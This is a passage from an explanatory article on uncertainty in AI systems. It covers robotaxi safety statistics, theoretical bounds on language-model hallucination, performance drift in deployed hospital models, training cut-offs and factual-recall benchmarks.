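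Driving 275 million miles passes RAND's test only if nobody died on the way. The calculation also assumes a single, constant death rate. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the current one. The roads also differ, because Waymo's own safety analysis covers five metropolitan areas, whereas the human death rate covers every road in the country.

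Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the equivalent test would need about 4 million injury-free miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles with 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is enough crashes to estimate the rate to within about 25%. Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Only a large error could overturn differences of that size.

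A system can perform well on average and still handle an uncommon situation badly. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Sataua reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to corrective changes. Waymo had therefore encountered such closures before November, and its cars still mishandled them. Missing mass measures only whether a kind of case has turned up, not whether the system handles it correctly.

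### From missing facts to false statements

A language model can produce text even where its data has gaps. Kalai and Vempala worked out how often that text should be false when it comes from a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. They studied *hallucinations*, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

One of their examples is a sentence about somebody's lunch: who ate what, where, when and why. A phone keyboard that predicts such sentences should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and an occasional wrong guess is acceptable. Suppose that 20% of the lunches in new text never appear in the training text. A good predictor has to reserve about 20% of its probability for such lunches. If developers use the same probabilities to generate text, about 20% of the lunches in the output will also be absent from the training text. The model has no information about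 which of these lunches took place, and the lunches that nobody ate vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

To make this precise, Kalai and Vempala extend calibration from answers to generated statements. Take all the statements that a model generates with the same probability z. The model is calibrated if those statements also have an average probability of z in real text. With probability at least 99% over the draw of the training data, they prove that

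hallucination rate ≥ S − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

S is the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are usually small. With a million possible falsehoods for every fact and 100 million documents, they are 0.03 and 0.07 percentage points. If a fifth of the facts appeared exactly once, a perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time. This lower bound can't be made much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also show that a nearly calibrated model can keep its hallucination rate close to S.

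The model in this argument isn't overconfident. It may spread its probability sensibly over thousands of possible lunches, giving each a tiny chance. The falsehood appears when the system picks one and prints it as a plain statement, without its probability.

The bound rests on strong assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from a world that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood.
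- The facts are arbitrary, so that once we know the training data, every statement absent from it is equally likely to be true.

Most of these assumptions favor the model, since errors in the training text or a changing world would normally add hallucinations. The assumption of arbitrariness works against the model. Kalai and Vempala point out that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and may hallucinate less. They also provide a weaker bound for cases where some statements missing from the training data are moderately more likely than others.

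### Generating answers and checking them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) derives a more general bound by comparing the task of generating valid responses with that of recognising them. A model that generates only valid responses could also be used to recognise them, so a model that is bad at recognising them must be bad at generating them.

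Call the set of valid responses V and the set of plausible errors E. The training text contains only valid responses, with probabilities p, and the model's own probabilities are p̂. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid responses drawn from p and half are errors picked from E with equal chances. We use the model to mark a response "valid" if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of quiz items that this procedure gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that the model generates an error, then

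err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of all responses above the threshold under p̂ and their total probability under p.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. An error that the model marks "valid" appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

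The other mistakes are valid responses below the threshold. If they make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the quiz, so twice their contribution to err_iiv is b. The model's total probability below the threshold is at least b − δ, by the definition of δ. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, must be on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

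If one person's birthday is absent from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 puts no response above the threshold of 1/364. It therefore marks every response "invalid" and gets half the quiz wrong, and δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

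A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, though it is no better at recognising the right date. This is consistent with the bound because the model gives probability 1 to a response that, in this example, never appears in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model won't normally escape like this. One can adjust the model by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that everything adds up to one. As the factor moves away from 1, the training loss changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not close to zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, and training would tend to find it. This argument covers training to predict text but not *post-training*, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It also doesn't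 show that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues deny that it is.

### One-off facts

The paper then applies the comparison to arbitrary facts and arrives back at Turing's estimate. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list and independently of all the other answers. The training data consist of N question-and-answer pairs, some of which may be "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that get an actual answer exactly once in the data, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, any training method satisfies

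err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary leaves out the correction terms, which can be large. For the collection of 1,000 birthdays above, the third term is about 2.4, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With 100 million birthday statements, the term shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, and the guaranteed rate for a model with δ = 0 is about 18%. The paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this case, so the theorem's bound is very close to the best possible.

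The errors in this result are on people who are absent from the training data. A model might memorise every one-off birthday, but those birthdays provide an estimate of how often users ask about absent people. The 20% is a share of questions rather than people, and it assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

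Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to give that response about as often as it appears in the text. But the people who wrote the text said "I don't know" when they lacked the answer and gave an answer when they had one, even if that answer appears nowhere else in the model's data.

### Giving up calibration

All these bounds subtract a term for miscalibration, so they are weaker for less calibrated models. But Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that making a model less calibrated prevents hallucination only if the model also stops producing statements that are absent from its data. They call the probability of producing such a statement the *innovation rate*.

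Their argument needs no notion of calibration. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements absent from the training data. As in Kalai and Vempala's setting, every absent statement has the same chance q of being true. The expected number of true ones is then q × |U|, which cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. With a million truths and a trillion absent statements, a new statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, however the model arrives at it. Das and Srivastava prove that for any δ between K/|U| and 1,

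hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now just the chance that the guarantee fails. For δ = 1% and the numbers above, at least 99.99% of the innovation rate consists of falsehoods.

A second theorem gives a much smaller minimum rate but holds with even greater certainty. If a model spreads its probability over many statements absent from the training data, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, those are almost certainly false too. In this setting, a model can completely avoid such errors only by producing nothing but statements from its training data.

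Under the weaker of their two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound became useless once the training set was large enough, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The bounds in Das and Srivastava's two theorems do not depend on the size of the training set, so a model that keeps producing new arbitrary statements keeps hallucinating at nearly the same rate.

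The theorems show that miscalibration can reduce hallucination, but only when it shifts probability from new statements to familiar ones or to "I don't know". The model then makes fewer new statements, so it can hallucinate less.

The result is narrower than it sounds, because in this framework a statement is true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. The equal-chances assumption also excludes reasoning. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down, so the assumption is false for sums. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination while still allowing innovation.

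One experiment tested the idea on very simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The models were trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and a generated text counted as a hallucination if it could not pass as a review. A human judge labelled about 900 texts, and four language models also acted as judges. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. The result is encouraging because the equal-chances assumption does not hold for reviews, but passing as a review is a test of coherence and has little to do with facts.

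### Testing the link

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the most direct experiments. Miao and Kearns first tested models that predict each item in a list only from the item before it. They trained these models on 10,000 entries from a film database, each with an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and controlled the share of facts that appeared only once by changing how often entries were repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

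A perfectly calibrated model would have reached about 100%. The lower figure doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly, because the exact relationship varied a great deal with the type of model and data. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more one-off facts lead to more hallucination, but it doesn't establish by how much.

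Miao and Kearns also tested the other half of the theory by deliberately making models less calibrated. They further trained T5-Small, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies. In one run, 27.65% of the biographies appeared only once. Late in training, they began to repeat 5% of the examples ten times each, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. When they prompted the model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

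Miao and Kearns's explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about a few facts, so it states those more often and makes doubtful claims less often. This fits well with Das and Srivastava's result. A possible drawback, which Miao and Kearns acknowledge, is that the model may keep bringing up the repeated facts even when they are irrelevant.

The effect only partly held in other models. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the models. The theory doesn't predict this dependence on timing, and all the models were small and old by 2026 standards. The review was also not entirely independent, since the paper's two listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

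### Where the assumptions fail

The theory fits birthdays much better than it fits most knowledge. Almost every country's capital appears many times in a large body of text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't imply that a model must get any capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that base models rarely do. Arithmetic is outside the theory for a different reason. A model that has learned the rules can work out which of two numbers is larger even if that pair is absent from its data, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to hallucinate the answer.

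Models also make errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. The validity comparison covers some of these, because a model can be bad at recognising valid responses for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model must continue "out of" the same way whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If both beginnings are equally common, it will fail to produce the correct ending, "her mind" or "his mind", at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Counting the letters in a word is hard for newer models partly because they process text in chunks of several letters.

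References to books and articles are harder to explain this way. Authors want readers, so even an obscure paper tends to appear on a personal website, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Both papers note that this is consistent with their theorems, which set a minimum hallucination rate that a model can exceed. They suggest that models invent references because they have to store titles alongside everything else and do so less reliably than a database would. That seems plausible, but it means that counting facts that appear only once cannot predict how often a model will invent a reference.

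## What happens when the world changes after training?

The guarantees of learning theory and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training set. That assumption tends to fail eventually once a model is in use. Hospitals change their record systems, customers change their habits and governors leave office. The model can then give worse answers even though nobody has altered it.

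### What can change

A distribution combines how common each input is, p(x), with the chance of each outcome given that input, p(y | x).

Statisticians call a change in only p(x) *covariate shift*. One hospital built a model to predict which patients would miss their MRI appointments. Prostate scans made up 2–3% of appointments in the training period but later rose to nearly 10%. The model's most useful clue had been that an appointment had no stated reason, and the share of such appointments fell from about 14% to 5–6%. *From prediction to practice* reports that the model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a 13-month live test. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who misses an appointment than to a random patient who attends, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The changed mix of appointments probably explains only part of the drop.

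How often each outcome occurs can also change. A larger share of a clinic's coughing patients have flu in winter than in summer, although flu looks much the same in both seasons.

Finally, the relation between input and outcome can change, so the same question has a new right answer. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 2 model with data up to September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, the governor in 2022, instead of Shapiro. Such changes can be less obvious. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes models of hospital waiting times trained on data from different periods. The average age of the waiting patients raised the predicted wait in some periods, lowered it in others and sometimes made no difference.

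These changes have no standard names. Engineers often use "data drift" for a change in inputs or outcomes and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between them, but some medical papers use "concept drift" for any decline in a model's performance.

### The same test with a rarer disease

Suppose a test catches 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 95% of those who don't. A hospital introduces it where 20% of patients have the disease, and then a screening programme uses it where only 2% do. For every 1,000 people tested:

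| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 27% |

The test recognises sick and healthy people exactly as well as before, but there are now fewer sick people to find and more healthy people it could wrongly flag. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.0% to 94.9%, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would think that nothing had gone wrong.

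This shift is easy to correct if we know the new prevalence. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05 = 18. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of 82%. At 2%, they rise from 1:49 to 18:49, or 27%. The correction fails if the test's 90% sensitivity or 95% specificity has also changed, perhaps because screening finds milder cases.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one unchanged version of it to the records of 7.2 million veterans. Between December 2016 and December 2020, the share of veterans who died or were hospitalized within 90 days of being scored fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among those the algorithm placed in the riskiest tenth,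 the share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, though the algorithm's overall accuracy hardly changed.

The lower outcome rate accounts for nearly all of this decline. The algorithm identified 48.4% of cases in the first year. If it had still identified 48.4% at the lower rate, about 14.4% of its flags would have been right, which is almost exactly what happened. Kolla and colleagues connect the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pandemic is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the fall in the outcome rate had already appeared in the 90 days after December 2019, when the virus was only beginning to reach American hospitals.

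### When a prediction changes the outcome

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's predictions turn out to be too low.

Suppose a group's default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains on the new data and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75%, then 19.4%, and settles at 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has reached this point *performatively stable*. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the distribution does not react too strongly to the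 model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. If each predicted percentage point of risk added more than a point of actual risk, the default rate would rise with each retraining until everybody defaulted.

A stable model may not be the best one. When the bank predicts a 20% default rate, its average squared error is 0.16. If it predicted no defaults, only 10% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.10, even though the prediction would be badly calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues show that under somewhat stronger conditions on the loss, the stable and best models are close together when the distribution reacts only weakly to the model.

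Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors want to predict an illness to prevent it. If a model's warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the records show a false alarm. A model retrained on those records may learn that similar patients are safe.

### A guarantee with an unknown term

Can theory limit the damage when the distribution changes? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every rule h in the family the developers are considering,

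error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + D + λ.

D measures the distance between the inputs in the two settings. Two rules in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and D is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest combined error, error_old(g) + error_new(g), that any single rule g in the family achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let g be that best joint rule.

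1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree.
2. By the definition of D, h and g disagree in the new setting at most D more often than in the old one.
3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the error of h in the old setting, plus D, plus the two errors of g.

Developers can estimate the old error from their labelled data. They can also estimate the distance D, with a margin for sampling error, from inputs alone by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller D is.

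λ is different because it includes an error rate in the new setting, and an error rate depends on the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that has learned from existing users and now serves a new one. Suppose the new user gets the same mix of email as everyone else, 30% of it newsletters, which the existing users want. D is then zero. If the new user also wants the newsletters, a filter that was perfect for the others stays perfect. If the new user considers them spam, the same filter is wrong about 30% of the email, and λ is at least 30%, because no single rule can satisfy both parties. The incoming messages are identical in the two cases, so only the new user's own labels can tell them apart.

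Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where people would want to transfer a model, since users mostly agree about what counts as spam. This is often reasonable, but the old data cannot confirm it. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model may still work well when the distance is large.

### Measuring the damage

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), an early systematic test, collected ten data sets with realistic shifts between training and test data. In one of them, models trained to find tumours in tissue slides were right on 93.2% of slides from the hospitals in their training set and 70.3% of slides from a new hospital. Part of that gap could exist because the new hospital's slides are harder to read.

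The team controlled for difficulty where it could. In a task of finding wheat heads in photographs, it tested two groups of models on the same images. Models trained on some pictures from the same fields as the test images scored 63.3%, while models trained only on pictures from other fields scored 49.6%. The second group therefore scored lower because it lacked the right training examples, rather than because the images were too hard to learn.

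Three training methods meant to make models more robust mostly failed to help. On the tumour slides, all three scored 59.5% to 68.4%, below ordinary training. The exception was detecting toxic comments, where one method raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still well below the 92.2% average across all comments.

We can't use WILDS to estimate how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with large drops in performance. They left out several realistic shifts that had reduced performance little or not at all, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places.

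Vela and colleagues studied ageing more directly. They took 32 data sets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, excluding any with abrupt changes, and applied four standard kinds of model to each. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and measured how its error changed as it aged. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and data set. That figure doesn't measure how serious the typical decline was, and the patterns ranged from slow decline to sudden failure after a year of good results. On one data set, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate, so time alone did not determine how a model aged.

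### Models at work in hospitals

More recent research has followed systems that hospitals use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four of them in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Each entry below gives the result before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
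|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too spread out. With a slope of 0.71, if the system predicts ten times the odds for one patient as for another, the real ratio is about five. In the first two systems, the slope fell clearly within six months while the AUROC barely changed. The systems still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their predicted risks were already misleading.

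This decline was only weakly correlated with changes in patient demographics. It was much more strongly correlated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the system made its prediction. These correlations come from four anonymous systems, and some of the early drop may reflect cleaner data in the original validation. But cleaner validation data would not explain why the slopes kept falling after the first six months.

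Sudden changes can have larger effects. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that a different sepsis model produced 43% more alerts in the first months of the pandemic, as the mix of patients and symptoms changed, and that its hospital temporarily switched it off.

A model's performance does not always fall when its inputs change. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a study from Western Australia, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission. They tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. A second classifier could distinguish the old visits from the new ones with an AUROC of 0.70, which showed that the inputs had changed. The original model's average AUROC was still 0.875 on the later visits, slightly above its 0.860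 on the earlier ones.

The model's probabilities held up less well. When Williams and colleagues added them up to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day, so an error of 3.6 percentage points per patient, always in the same direction, could produce a miss that large. Such an error hardly affects how patients are ranked, but it matters for planning beds.

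### Language models and their cut-off dates

A language model's *training cut-off* is the date its training data end. Without access to newer information, the model can answer questions about later events only by inference or luck. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured where models' knowledge ends, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy and defined the model's boundary as the first month at which the curve reached its lower level.

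| Model | Released | Developer's stated cut-off | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

All of these models were months out of date when they were released. Models also tend to know less about the last months before their training cutoff. Haiku 5.5 began to do worse on facts from October 2025, eight months before its cutoff. This is probably because people go on writing about events long after they happen, so a training set contains relatively little about its final months.

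Li and colleagues also asked for the earnings per share of 50 large American companies, counting answers as correct if they were within five cents or 10%. Sol recalled 87% of the figures published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after its boundary. The accuracy of an older model used as a control fell by about 9 points on the same questions, so harder questions explain only a small part of Sol's drop. When the models instead received recent accounts and had to forecast the next quarter's earnings, Sol's errors did not grow significantly relative to the control's. Sol apparently could still work from figures it was given, even though it lacked many of the newer facts.

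Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their training cut-off. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events, with instructions to write "I don't know" if they did not have the answer. On events after the measured cut-off, the small model Gemma 3-4B declined to answer about 13% of the time, and GPT-4o about 99%. Users also can't rely on asking a model for its cut-off, since Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year before the date that both its developer and the test indicated.

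Questions about facts that have changed since the training cut-off are harder to recognise than questions about new events, because the model has learned an answer that used to be right. Elbadry and colleagues found that ordinary confidence checks were close to chance at identifying these changed facts.

A later cut-off should reduce such errors, but its effect is hard to isolate. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared how well two OpenAI models spotted invented references. GPT-5.4's training data ends 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, and its rate of wrongly rejecting genuine papers from 2024 and earlier was 28 percentage points lower. The difference was larger, 42 points, for papers from 2025, which *HALLMARK* treats as later than both cut-offs. *HALLMARK* suggests that papers become unfamiliar gradually, but the newer model may just have been less likely to reject references in general.

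The wording of the questions also matters. In *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 scored about one point lower on events after its cut-off than on earlier events when the questions kept the news items' original wording, but almost three points higher when another model had rephrased them.

### Preparing, retraining and monitoring

Many shifts are predictable enough to prepare for. A clinic that knows the new prevalence can correct its test results, and the wheat experiment showed that a model can improve greatly with some examples from the new setting. Other models stay accurate with little adjustment. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline in the veterans' algorithm between its 2016 and 2018 scores, and Vela and colleagues found models of weather and patient numbers whose errors barely changed for years. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts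 deaths after surgery did slightly worse in live use than in development but still performed well.

Regular retraining helps when the world changes gradually. Williams and colleagues retrained their admissions model on all the data available up to that point. Retraining every six months cut the average bed error from 7.4 to 4.0 a day, and retraining every three months cut it to 4.5, but the difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant. The retrained models' bed error still rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that old data can make predictions worse, because recent changes may carry too little weight when a model learns from the whole history.

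Retraining also requires known outcomes, which take time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed diagnoses arrived two to eight weeks after the outpatient system's predictions, and collecting enough of them takes longer. Until then, the hospital is using a model fitted to an earlier period. Missing inputs and delays are visible immediately, and Kopanitsa found that they tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration, so they are useful early signs. But monitoring inputs cannot reveal every change in the right answers. For example, an election can change who governs Pennsylvania without changing how people word the question.

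Less is known about how well these remedies work in daily practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that most evidence for automated retraining came from historical, simulated or synthetic data. It also found that reviewers widely recommend monitoring, but that hospitals lack settled standards for what to measure, how often to measure it and how large a decline should lead to action.

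## Can more data, larger models or web search remove the uncertainty?

Developers can retrain a model to keep its knowledge recent. They can also train larger models on more text, let models reason step by step before answering, and connect them to a search engine. These methods have greatly reduced language models' uncertainty in a short time, but they cannot remove all of it, because some questions cannot be answered with any amount of text, reasoning or searching.

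### From 4.8 to 67 on a test of obscure facts

In November 2025, the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or discarded ambiguous ones, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. One question is how much energy a short ton of coal coke contains, to one decimal place. The models had no search engine or other tools, so the test measured what they could recall. They had instructions to answer only if they were confident.

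The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Partly right answers and abstentions receive 0 points. A model that answers every question and gets half right and half wrong scores 0 overall, as does a model that never answers.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and, judging by its score, about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% correctly but about half incorrectly, which gives a score of about −10.

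By December 2026 the top score was 67. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 79% of its answers right, about twice the best figure 13 months earlier. The questions had also become harder. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the "saturated" ones, which had become so easy that they no longer separated strong models, and most models' scores fell as a result. The new version has 3,000 questions and still allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

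Fable got 79% of the questions right. If subtracting the percentage it got wrong leaves 67%, it answered about 12% wrongly. It failed to get 21% right, so about 57% of its failures were wrong answers, and the rest were abstentions or partly right answers. Because both published figures are rounded, wrong answers could make up anywhere from 51% to 63% of its failures.

For Claude 4.1 Opus, the share was about 49%. The top model's wrong answers fell from 31 to 12 per 100 questions because it got many more questions right. When it lacked the right answer, it was apparently no more likely to decline to answer. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of questions differ and those that remained may be the most likely to lead to confident mistakes.

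Artificial Analysis calls this share the *hallucination rate*:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstentions).

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, led the test in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). At its medium reasoning setting, it had a hallucination rate of only 4%, which means that of every 100 questions it failed to get right, it answered about four wrongly and declined the others or got them partly right. It therefore answered at most about 4% of the whole test wrongly, a third of Fable's figure. But it also got fewer questions right than Fable. Its share was at most about two thirds, because with so few wrong answers, a higher share would have put its score above 64, and no model other than Fable scored that high. Fable is the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but Carbon may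 be better when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The far smaller model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Knowing less can even make it easier for a model to recognize when to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how far to trust its answer.

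### Getting easy questions right every time

Models can also fail when they have all the information they need. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simple questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, which change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team kept the family only if at least three of them answered correctly. A typical question took a person about a minute.

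The team gave every prompt six times to each of 18 models. Its strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each of the four prompts in a family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
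| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Even the weakest models could nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell independently and evenly across the prompts, a 97.8% success rate would produce a perfect run of 16 tries only about 70% of the time. The model did better because its errors clustered on a few prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

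A model's success on one question is weak evidence that it will answer close variants correctly. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong.

Kelly and colleagues had another AI model classify the wrong answers. About 73% came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail in a familiar question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle with one altered condition. Such errors are a by-product of generalisation and occur when a pattern from the training data is strong enough to override the prompt. The model declined to commit itself in only 4% of the wrong answers.

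The exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The team also removed questions that more than one of the four people had missed, which favoured people. Even so, a single person got only 90.8% of the remaining original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try across the whole exam. The best models have largely caught up with people on one-off questions of this kind, but they are less suitable for a job that must go right thousands of times in a row.

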